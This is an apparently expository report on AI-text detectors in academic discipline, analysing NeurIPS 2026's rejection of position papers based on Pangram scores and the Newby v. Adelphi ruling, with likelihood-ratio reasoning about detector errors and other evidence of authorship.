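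## NeurIPS 2026: papers rejected on a detector's score

NeurIPS also used an ordinary detector in 2026, this time on authors' papers. Its position paper track takes papers that argue for what machine learning researchers should do, while papers in the other tracks mostly report results. NeurIPS's *Call for Position Papers* (2026) let authors use AI in their research but required people to write the paper itself, with AI "only for copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". Authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule.

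On 2 June 2026 the track's chairs announced the results of their check in NeurIPS's *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (2026). Pangram had given 273 of 969 submissions (28.2%) a score of 100%. After further tests, the chairs rejected 178 papers (18.4%) without review. For another 123 (12.7%), they told authors to supply evidence that they had followed the rule.

### How Pangram scores a whole paper

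Pangram builds a paper's score in four steps:

1. Split the text into windows of about 250 to 350 words.
2. Estimate the probability that each window contains AI-generated text.
3. Flag every window whose probability is above 0.75.
4. Divide the number of flagged windows by the total number of windows.

A 6,000-word paper has about 20 windows. If Pangram flags 18 of them, the score is 90%.

The score is the percentage of a paper's windows that the detector flags, not the percentage of its words that AI wrote. Suppose a detector flags any window in which a model wrote at least a quarter of the words. A paper with 25% AI text in every window would score 100%, although its author wrote 75% of it. If the same amount of AI text filled five of the paper's 20 windows and the other 15 had none, the paper would score 25%. With 20% AI text in every window, it would score 0%. The chairs therefore take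 a score of 100% to mean substantial AI use in many parts of a paper, not that AI wrote every word.

### What shorter windows changed

To locate AI text more precisely, the chairs tried windows of about 100 and 50 words. They first tested these on ten "position papers" that they had ChatGPT write, then ran the 100-word windows on the submissions:

| Window | Average score, ChatGPT papers | ChatGPT papers scoring 90% or more | Submissions scoring 90% or more | Submissions scoring 100% |
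|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 300 words | 100% | 10 of 10 | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| About 100 words | 91% | 7 of 10 | 12.7% | 2.2% |
| About 50 words | 62% | 0 of 10 | not reported | not reported |

Shorter windows can separate a person's paragraph from the AI-written one next to it, as the chairs wanted, but they give the detector less evidence. If each word contributed independently, the average gap in evidence between human and AI text would grow in proportion to the window's length, while the random spread would grow only with the square root of the length. Cutting a window from 300 words to 100 would therefore shrink the gap, relative to the spread, by a factor of about 1.7 (√3).

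The ten ChatGPT papers give a rough idea of how much each effect contributed. A model had written all of them, yet three fell below 90%. If every submission above 90% had been like these, about 70% of them would have stayed there. That would be 30% of all submissions, but only 12.7% of all submissions stayed above 90%. With just ten test papers, the true figure could be 35% instead of 70%, but that would still leave 15% of all submissions above 90%. So many of the papers that dropped were probably mixed works, or contained AI text that Pangram recognises less easily than plain ChatGPT output.

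The chairs based their decisions on the 100-word windows. They accepted missing more AI text to get firmer evidence about the papers they flagged.

### The grounds for rejection

The chairs combined the score with other information about the authors:

| Score | Further condition | Decision | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Reject, no appeal | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them above this threshold, or had another paper rejected without review | Reject, no appeal | 79 |
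| 50% or more | The author declared no AI use, or made no declaration | Reject, no appeal | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Reject unless the authors supply evidence | 123 |

Some of the published figures conflict. The chairs report 969 submissions in the text but 971 in the table comparing conferences. They say 12.7% of submissions scored 90% or more, which would be about 123 papers, but the table of decisions lists only 77 at that level. They also give 12.7% and 123 for the papers that scored between 80% and 90%, whose authors had to supply evidence. They do not explain the discrepancy.

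The further conditions are weaker evidence than they seem. A second flagged paper by the same author only partly confirms the first flag, because a detector that wrongly flags one of a writer's papers is more likely to wrongly flag another.

Under the condition about declarations, an author who truthfully denied using AI would have the paper rejected at a score of 50% and could not appeal, while an author who admitted using AI and scored 85% could still send in evidence. A high score alongside a denial may well mean the author lied, but it could also be a false positive.

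Other conferences gave detectors a smaller role. ICLR, another large machine learning conference, planned to use detectors only for triage and have its area chairs review flagged papers, according to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*. ICML relied on its hidden phrases and, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, used no general AI-text detector.

### Comparison with other conferences

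The chairs also ran Pangram, with its default windows, on papers from other venues. These included the NeurIPS track on datasets and evaluations, and FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing whose papers resemble many position papers.

| Venue | Papers | Scoring 50% or more | Scoring 90% or more | Scoring 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT 2022 | 159 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
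| FAccT 2025 | 204 | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| NeurIPS datasets track 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| NeurIPS position papers 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |

The FAccT papers from 2022 are the most useful control because they predate ChatGPT. None of the 159 scored 50% or more, so the true share of such papers that would is probably below 1.9%. At that rate, if all 971 papers had been written without AI, Pangram would have scored at most about 18 of them at 50% or more, but it scored 273 at 100%. False positives on unaided human writing can therefore explain only a small part of those scores, and Pangram's much larger audits suggest that they explain almost none.

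But the 2022 papers were written without ChatGPT, while the 2026 rule allowed authors to polish their prose with it. To know how many rule-abiding authors a threshold would flag, the chairs needed the flag rate for human-written papers with permitted AI editing, which the 2022 papers cannot provide.

The NeurIPS figures are also not fully comparable with those from FAccT 2025, because they cover submissions, while the FAccT papers had passed peer review. Reviewers may have kept many AI-written papers out of the FAccT sample by rejecting them.

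### Twelve uses of AI on ten passages

The chairs looked at permitted editing in a separate experiment. They took a random 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers from 2022 and had GPT-5.5 process it in 12 ways. They classified ten of these by whether they would break the rule. The middle columns below follow from their descriptions:

| Use of AI | Source of the ideas | Source of the wording | Allowed? |
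|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Person | Person | Clearly |
| Light copy-editing | Person | Mostly the person | Clearly |
| Heavy line editing | Person | Both | Borderline |
| Restructuring paragraphs or the argument | Person | Both | Borderline |
| Alternating edits by person and model | Mostly the person | Both | Borderline |
| Translation, including back into the first language | Person | Mostly the model | Borderline |
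| Generation from a one-sentence plan | Mostly the model | Model | No |
| Rewriting that changes claims or reasoning | Both | Mostly the model | No |
| A new passage from a topic, examples or instructions | Mostly the model | Model | No |
| Minor human edits to an AI passage | Mostly the model | Mostly the model | No |

The other two were diagnostic tests. One inserted chatbot phrases such as "Sure, here is your paragraph" into human text. The other replaced the end of each passage with the model's completion, so that AI text made up between 5% and 95% of the whole.

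NeurIPS reports that Pangram flagged the clearly impermissible passages and none of the permissible ones, even those whose wording had changed substantially. Pangram never flagged a passage when the model had completed 20% or less of it.

These results support the chairs' interpretation of high scores, but they come from only ten passages. With no flags among ten, the true flag rate could be as high as 26%. Ten correct flags out of ten would still be consistent with a recall of only 74%. Pooling all the permissible uses adds little information, because every version comes from the same ten originals.

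Suppose half of the 971 submissions had undergone only permitted editing. If 5% of those papers crossed the threshold for rejection, the chairs would wrongly reject about 24. At 0.5%, they would wrongly reject two or three. An experiment on ten such papers would probably produce no flags at either rate. The chance of that is 60% if the rate is 5%, and 95% if it is 0.5%.

A paper scores 90% only if the detector flags many of its windows, which protects authors from the detector's scattered errors. Authors are less protected if they ask the same model to edit every paragraph with the same prompt, because the edits would leave similar traces throughout.

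The wording of that request may matter a great deal. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, one commercial detector flagged at least 64% of human abstracts after light AI editing. At that rate, the chance of ten unflagged passages in a row would be about 1 in 27,000, so luck alone can't plausibly explain the difference between the two experiments. In *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars* (2026), the blogger Jessica Hullman notes that Pangram will flag human text that a model has rewritten unless the author limits the model to fixing errors. An author who asks a model to "improve" a paragraph may expect copy-editing and get something much closer to a rewrite.

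### The same words with different histories

Two authors could both submit papers containing the sentence "Benchmarks should carry an expiry date, because models eventually train on the answers." One might have written a clumsy paragraph with both the claim and the reason, then asked a model to tighten it. Under the chairs' scheme, this is heavy line editing, which is borderline permissible. The other might have typed "argue that benchmarks should expire" and let the model supply the reason. This is generating text from a one-sentence plan, which is forbidden.

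A detector computes its score from the words alone, so it must give both sentences the same score, however much training data it has. Over a whole passage, the two routes often leave different traces, because an edited draft tends to keep some of its author's wording. This is probably why Pangram could separate many of the chairs' examples. The traces disappear as the model replaces more of the original wording, although the ideas may still be the author's.

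Detectors that rely on style can also miss AI use. If an author rewrites a model's argument in their own words, a detector is unlikely to flag the result. When Russell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate news articles, Pangram's AI scores fell on average, even though GPT-4.1 had produced the wording of the translations.

Whether these texts are "AI-generated" depends on whether the label refers to wording or ideas. A translated paper is AI-generated in its wording but not its ideas, and the reverse is true of an AI's argument rewritten by a person. The chairs' rule is mainly about wording, since it requires people to write the final paper. But the chairs also considered ideas when classifying uses of AI, since they treated translation as borderline and generation from a plan as clearly forbidden, even though AI produces the wording in both cases.

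### When a flag justifies rejection

Jessica Hullman's *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (2026) models how much this distinction matters for the decision to reject. In her starting example, 40% of authors have their own ideas and do much of the writing, 40% leave much of the thinking and writing to AI, and 20% have their own ideas but get AI to write them up. Pangram flags almost none of the first group and nearly all of the other two.

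Suppose the conference only wants to reject papers whose authors left the thinking to AI. They wrote

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 67%

of the flagged papers. If rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as letting an unacceptable one through, rejection makes sense only when this share, P, satisfies P > 2(1 − P), which means above two thirds. The example is exactly on the boundary. If the share of authors who use AI only to write up their own ideas rises from 20% to 25%, at the expense of the first group, P falls to 62% and the flag is no longer enough.

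The answer is very different if the conference wants to reject all papers that AI wrote, whoever had the ideas. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 for the first group, more than 99.99% of flags would be right. Hullman acknowledges that her percentages are guesses, and the false-positive rate may be higher for authors who used AI to polish their papers. Still, the example shows how people can agree about Pangram's accuracy but disagree about rejecting papers based on its results.

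The chairs defend forbidding AI writing even when the ideas are the authors' own. They argue that AI-written text can depart from what its authors meant, and that reviewers then have to do the checking. Reviewers can't tell from a paper whether its authors verified every line, and the chairs considered authors' declarations unreliable because so many submissions appeared to break the rule. These are reasons to forbid AI writing in advance, but they don't by themselves establish that a particular paper broke the rule.

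Hullman also warns that authors may put effort into avoiding dashes and other supposed signs of AI, which doesn't improve their research. But she thinks the flood of poor AI-written papers is currently a bigger threat to science than discouraging AI writing.

### Thresholds and the burden of proof

Authors knew the rule when they submitted, but the call for papers did not name a detector or a threshold. The chairs chose shorter windows after seeing that 28.2% of papers had scored 100%, and the post presents the decision thresholds after those results. Anyone who sets a threshold using the same papers it will be applied to could, even without bad intent, pick one that gives an acceptable number of rejections.

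The chairs reply that they chose conservative thresholds to limit false positives. The change of window supports this, since it cut the share of papers scoring 90% or more by over two thirds. It would have been safer to choose the window, the threshold and the further conditions using the 2025 submissions, then apply them unchanged in 2026. The chairs could not have measured a false-positive rate on the 2025 papers, because nobody knows how those papers were written, but setting the rules in advance would have prevented them from adjusting the rules to the papers they were judging.

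A further objection is that authors had to prove their innocence. Those who could appeal had until 15 June, 13 days after the announcement, to provide:

- an online version of the paper with its edit history;
- a version from before the use of AI, with the substance already in place, and one from just after the heaviest AI edits;
- an analysis showing that AI had added no new substance and that people had checked the result.

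The chairs said they might accept well-motivated equivalents. They argue that the research community should not have to tell careful from careless AI use, and that authors who rely heavily on AI should keep records. This is a reasonable rule for future conferences. In 2026 it came too late, because the call had not told authors to keep drafts, and someone who had overwritten a single file could have followed the rule on AI use without being able to prove it. For the 178 papers rejected outright, authors normally had no opportunity to offer such proof.

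### The appeals and other evidence about authorship

It is unclear how many of the 123 papers their authors defended successfully, how many they withdrew, and how many the chairs rejected. The chairs' post came before the deadline, and NeurIPS's June 2026 newsletter only repeats the original figures. In late November, none of the ten newest posts on the conference's blog was devoted to the appeals, and the most recent, NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), was about another track. A high success rate would have suggested that scores between 80% and 90% often resulted from permitted editing, but a low rate would have been harder to interpret because some authors may have lacked old drafts.

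Questioning authors, like checking an edit history, can provide evidence about how a paper was written that the finished text cannot. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, who had led the effort at ICML, tried this as a co-editor-in-chief of the machine learning journal TMLR. According to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), he picked ten submissions that the journal would otherwise have rejected without review and invited their authors to a conversation. One author withdrew, one was too busy and one missed the appointment. Shah asked the other seven about the problem, the notation and the claimed results, then about technical details. Three could not answer basic questions, and the journal rejected all ten papers.

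Shah had chosen papers already headed for rejection, so his trial does not measure how often people with sound papers would fail. The questions also test understanding rather than who wrote the text, so an author who had developed an argument and let AI write it up could answer all of them and still have broken the NeurIPS rule. Hullman reports that STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, now requires a video in which the authors explain their paper. The video also checks whether people understand and can answer for their work, which a detector's score cannot measure.

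## Newby v. Adelphi: a detector's score as evidence against one student

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University, handed in a history essay. Turnitin, a widely used program for checking student work, scored it as 100% AI-generated. Adelphi found that he had broken its rules, and he sued. On 28 January 2026 the Supreme Court in Nassau County, a New York state trial court, annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear his record (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, 2026).

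### The accusation

Newby has autism, and a tutor from Adelphi's support programme for autistic students had helped him with the essay. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and asked him about it. Oelze reported that Newby denied using AI to write the essay but admitted using Grammarly, a writing assistant that can also generate text. According to Newsday, Newby said he had mentioned grammatical help from tutors, not Grammarly. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, and both gave a 0% chance that AI had written it.

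Adelphi's case rested on more than Turnitin's score. Oelze's syllabus banned AI even for brainstorming, and he had told Newby that an earlier piece needed more of his own voice. In court papers, Oelze wrote that Turnitin's 100% score was the highest he had seen, but that he had not treated it as conclusive. He also thought the writing was too sophisticated for a new student, and noted that Newby had strayed from the course's subject, left out required details and cited works not on the reading list. Adelphi called Turnitin reliable and accurate, and pointed to Oelze's ten years of grading as a full-time professor.

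In December, Michael LaCombe, the academic integrity officer, found Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. A second violation could have led to suspension or expulsion. The next day, Oelze emailed Newby that he had expected LaCombe's office to reach its own decision, and suggested that Newby write back that AI had not written the essay. LaCombe denied Newby's appeal, saying that a group of faculty had found the evidence sufficient.

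### What the judge decided

Newby sued under Article 78, a New York procedure in which a judge asks whether an institution acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules. Justice Randy Sue Marber ruled for him on four grounds:

1. Oelze's email undermined the accusation on which the finding and the failed appeal both rested. She therefore called them "without valid basis and devoid of reason".
2. Newby had no adviser, although Adelphi's code of conduct promised him one. Adelphi had argued that only its separate academic integrity code applied.
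3. LaCombe did not consider the results from the other two detectors.
4. LaCombe made the original decision and also ruled on the appeal.

Only the first ground concerns the strength of the case against Newby, and it depends on the email rather than on Turnitin's reliability. The email can also be read more narrowly than the judge read it, since Oelze expected an independent review but did not withdraw his report. The other three grounds concern procedure. The law firm LCW stresses them in *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record* (2026), and advises schools to have appeals heard by someone who was not involved in the first decision.

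The judge made no finding about Turnitin's accuracy or about who wrote the essay, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found Newby had not used AI. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* reports that the judge found the allegations "completely false", but those words were Newby's. The ruling does not forbid universities to use detectors, and it does not bind other courts because it is a trial court's decision. Adelphi told Newsday that it was evaluating the decision. Newby's family had spent a six-figure sum on the case.

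The law firm Steptoe contrasts the case with *Yang v. Neprash*, in which a doctoral student sued officials at the University of Minnesota after it expelled him for using AI in an exam. His professor had noticed ideas that the class had not covered and a change of style, and no detector was involved. A federal court dismissed the suit in 2025 because the student had received detailed notice, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and an appeal. In both cases the university's procedure mattered more than whether the student had used AI.

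### A novel withdrawn without a hearing

Authors accused of using AI may not get the hearing and appeal that Adelphi's rules promised Newby. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette cancelled the American edition of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, and discontinued the British one after readers argued that AI wrote parts of it. This was a commercial decision, with no such hearing or appeal. Ballard denied using AI herself and said that an acquaintance she had hired to edit an earlier, self-published version had used it. If her account is right, a detector could correctly identify AI wording in the book without showing who put it there.

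### The likelihood ratio

Forensic experts often express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under two explanations. For a detector's flag,

likelihood ratio = P(flag, if AI wrote the essay) / P(flag, if the student wrote it).

The numerator is the detector's recall and the denominator its false-positive rate. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) gives the rule for using the ratio:

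odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The expert supplies the ratio, and the judge or jury supplies the earlier odds. Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the rate that Turnitin gives for its own product. The ratio is then 90% divided by 1%, or 90. If a teacher thought, before running the detector, that there was a 10% chance the student had used AI, the odds were 1 to 9. A positive result multiplies them by 90, which gives 90 to 9, or 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. This is the base-rate calculation from the first section, applied to one person.

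The false-positive rate has to come from writing like the student's. Newby's mother described going through his essays with him sentence by sentence to improve the wording, and nobody has published a false-positive rate for essays written that way. If that rate were 5%, the ratio would drop to 18 and the teacher's 10% suspicion would rise only to 67%. A score of exactly 100% may be stronger evidence than an ordinary flag, but to judge that, Adelphi would have needed to know how many human essays score 100%.

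The earlier suspicion also has to come from something other than the style the detector measures. Oelze's points about unassigned works and missing details meet that condition fairly well. His impression that the prose was too polished for a first-year student does not, because the same polish may have caused the high score, and counting both in full would then count the same evidence twice.

### Which two explanations

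A flag can be strong evidence against one innocent explanation and weak evidence against another. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, argue that institutions should compare a way of working that their rules permit with one that they prohibit, rather than human text with AI text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* has figures that show how much this matters. Its researchers had a model either rewrite published abstracts or write new ones from the full articles. These are the flag rates for 306 papers from 2013 to 2015:

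| Abstract | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Original rewritten by a model | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| New, written by a model from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% |

Pangram flagged none of the 306 human originals, so its true false-positive rate is probably below 1%. A flag is therefore at least about 100 times as likely for a new AI abstract as for an untouched human one, but only 1.5 times as likely as for a human abstract that a model has rewritten (97.4% against 64.4%). If a teacher thought a new AI abstract and a rewritten human one were equally likely, a flag would raise the probability of a new AI abstract from 50% to 60%.

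The prompt asked the model to improve the prose and make at least some changes, so these edits were heavier than grammar correction. Detectors also differ. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of Kazakh, one detector flagged 82.5% of passages that a model had continued from a human opening of about 50 words, but 7.7% of human passages that AI had polished. The dispute over Grammarly mattered in Newby's case because a student who ran his own essay through it could have received a high score without asking a model to write anything.

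### Two detectors against one

One detector flagged Newby's essay as AI-generated and two did not. If the detectors' errors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. When a detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags an essay, the ratio is 0.90/0.01, or 90. When it does not, the ratio is the miss rate divided by the share of human essays it clears, which is 0.10/0.99, or about 0.1. If all three detectors were this good, their combined ratio would be 90 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.9, and the three results together would barely change the teacher's suspicion.

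If the detectors differed in quality, a majority vote would not give the same answer. If the two that cleared the essay caught only 30% of AI essays, each clean result would have a ratio of about 0.7. The combined ratio would then be 45, which would raise the 10% suspicion to 83%. The judge faulted LaCombe for ignoring the two results but did not say how much weight they deserved.

Detectors also tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. All seven detectors tested by Liang and colleagues wrongly flagged the same 18 of 91 human-written TOEFL essays. Their average false-positive rate was 61%, so if their errors had been independent, all seven would be expected to flag the same three essays or so at most (91 × 0.61⁷).

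A second detector's flag can be much weaker evidence when both detectors make the same mistakes. Suppose the second detector also flags 40% of the human essays that the first wrongly flagged, and 95% of the AI essays that the first caught. The second flag then has a likelihood ratio of 2.4 instead of 90.

Some pairs of detectors make more similar errors than others. Visokay and colleagues found that false alarms from two differently built detectors overlapped about as often as chance would predict, although their misses were correlated. They did not count the newest commercial version of Pangram separately from the open version, because the two make such similar errors. Two differently built detectors can therefore confirm each other's results, provided that someone has checked how often their false alarms overlap on the kind of writing in question.

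Overall agreement between detectors is a poor substitute for that check. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* measured the agreement between Pangram and GPTZero with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.50 to 0.54, and it fell to about 0.2 after a rewriting tool had processed the texts. Two accurate detectors would often agree because both are right, so a high kappa does not show whether they make the same mistakes.

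### Choosing among verdicts

Detectors can disagree widely about the same text, as they did when Park and colleagues ran them on the same human-written documents. Someone who can pick a detector after seeing the results can therefore often get the verdict they want.

Suppose a student tries five detectors, each of which independently misses 40% of AI essays, and shows the teacher two clean results. If AI wrote the essay, the chance that at least two of the five will clear it is 66%, compared with 16% that both would if the student had named only two in advance. A student who wrote the essay would nearly always get two clean results either way, so picking the results afterwards makes them about four times weaker as evidence. A teacher who tries detectors until one flags an essay creates the opposite bias. Nothing in the decision suggests that Newby's parents tried more than two. A university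 can avoid the problem by naming its detector and threshold beforehand and disclosing every result.

### How the assignment can change the score

A strict assignment or template can also change a detector's score. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* tests this on Russian texts with four research methods: a style index, a trained classifier, a measure based on word probabilities, and a language model used as a judge. It does not test commercial detectors. Four language models each wrote texts for the same 45 tasks under a neutral brief, a strict editorial brief, and a brief that told them to avoid typical AI style.

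The strict brief raised the style index by 3.3 points out of 100 and the classifier's probability by about 5 percentage points compared with the neutral brief. The other two methods showed no clear change. Texts written under the brief to avoid AI style scored as less AI-generated on three methods and slightly more so with the judge. These effects are small, and they do not directly measure what a template does to honest writing, because models wrote all the texts in this comparison.

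On the study's human texts, all from before 2022, the classifier's median false-positive rate was 6.6% for scientific papers, 3.4% for translations and 1.3% for news. When its training included no commercial web text, it wrongly flagged 31% of the human texts in that test. But each genre came from its own sources, so the differences may be due to the genre, its editorial rules or how the texts were collected.

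Formatting had a much larger effect in one case. Removing the bold type from an AI-written text left its words unchanged but changed which lines the program treated as headings. In all six applicable versions of the classifier, the estimated probability that the text was AI-generated fell from at least 97% to at most 23%.

The study could not isolate the effect of length, because its method of shortening texts also removed most of the paragraph breaks. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* gives a clearer result for Kazakh, where one detector wrongly flagged 7.6% of human passages at full length and 24.4% when only the first 50 words remained. This may be partly because the AI texts in the detector's training data were shorter than the human ones, so it could have learned to treat brevity as a sign of AI.

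### Drafts, version history and questions

Evidence about how a student worked can settle more than a second detector can, but every kind has gaps:

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open | How someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and drafts | The ideas and wording developed over time | Who produced the first draft | Have a model write rough versions |
| Version history | When text appeared and how it changed | Where the typed words came from | Retype generated text in stages |
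| Keystroke log | Someone typed, paused and revised | Work on paper or in another program | Retype, or mix real writing with generated passages |
| Tutor's account | What help the student received | Work outside the sessions | Bring a generated draft to the tutor |
| Oral questioning | The student understands the essay now | Who wrote it | Study the generated essay first |
| Supervised rewriting | What the student can write unaided | How the earlier essay came about | Memorise a prepared answer |

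*Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) proposes a way to tell composing from retyping. When people compose, the delay before one keystroke is slightly correlated with the delay before the next. The correlation was about 0.11 in data from 300 writers and about zero in a simulated replay with random delays. It may fall somewhere in between when a person copies out generated text. According to the paper, a single check can also miss generated passages pasted in among real writing.

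Faking a long history takes effort, so a detailed one can still outweigh a flag. Suppose 80% of honest students and 5% of those who had AI write the essay could produce a document history showing many hours of gradual writing. Such a history would have a ratio of about 0.06 (0.05/0.80) and would lower the 91% from the earlier example to 38%. A missing history is weaker evidence. On the same figures, it would be 4.75 times as likely for a student who used AI (0.95/0.20), but the ratio would be much closer to 1 at a university where many honest students overwrite their drafts. Authors asked for old versions at NeurIPS had the same problem.

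Plagiarism Today argues that Adelphi could probably have resolved the matter by interviewing the tutors and examining Newby's files. His mother told Newsday that he had filled several notebooks with handwritten notes. The decision mentions no interview with a tutor or examination of drafts. Questioning Newby orally would have needed more care, because he also has language and auditory processing disorders and could have answered badly about an essay he had written himself.

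### Whether detectors belong in discipline

Steptoe recommends treating a flag as a reason to follow up with the student, and Turnitin advises against using its score as the only factor. The argument for this position is that the best commercial detectors now rarely flag unaided human writing, as Isley and colleagues found with old admissions essays, and that teachers with thousands of submissions need some way to decide which to look at. Jim Samuel, an AI researcher at Rutgers University, stresses the danger of false accusations but told Newsday that doing nothing would also be harmful if students concluded they could get top grades with AI.

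Other educators want no detectors at all. Montclair State University advises its faculty not to use them, and its interim associate provost, Emily Isaacs, told Newsday that they are usually right but that "you can't count on them". Some colleges have banned them. An inquiry is itself a burden on a student, and one who kept no drafts may be unable to end it. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, the detectors flagged under 4% of AI-written or AI-edited abstracts after a rewriting tool had altered them, while Pangram flagged most of the human abstracts that a model had openly reworked. A student who sets out to cheat may therefore face less risk than one who asks a model to improve a paragraph.

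These objections are strongest where a flag shifts the burden of proof to the student. They are weaker where a flag leads only to a conversation, as long as the university uses a detector with a known low false-positive rate and drops the matter if it finds no other evidence. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia would allow a finding of "insufficient evidence" instead of a verdict, particularly for short texts with no record of how they were written.

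The philosopher James Brusseau of Pace University told Newsday that how many false accusations are tolerable also depends on the penalty. If flagged students only have to redo the assignment under a professor's supervision, innocent students will do well and lose little but time. Newby had offered to rewrite his essay when he first answered the accusation.
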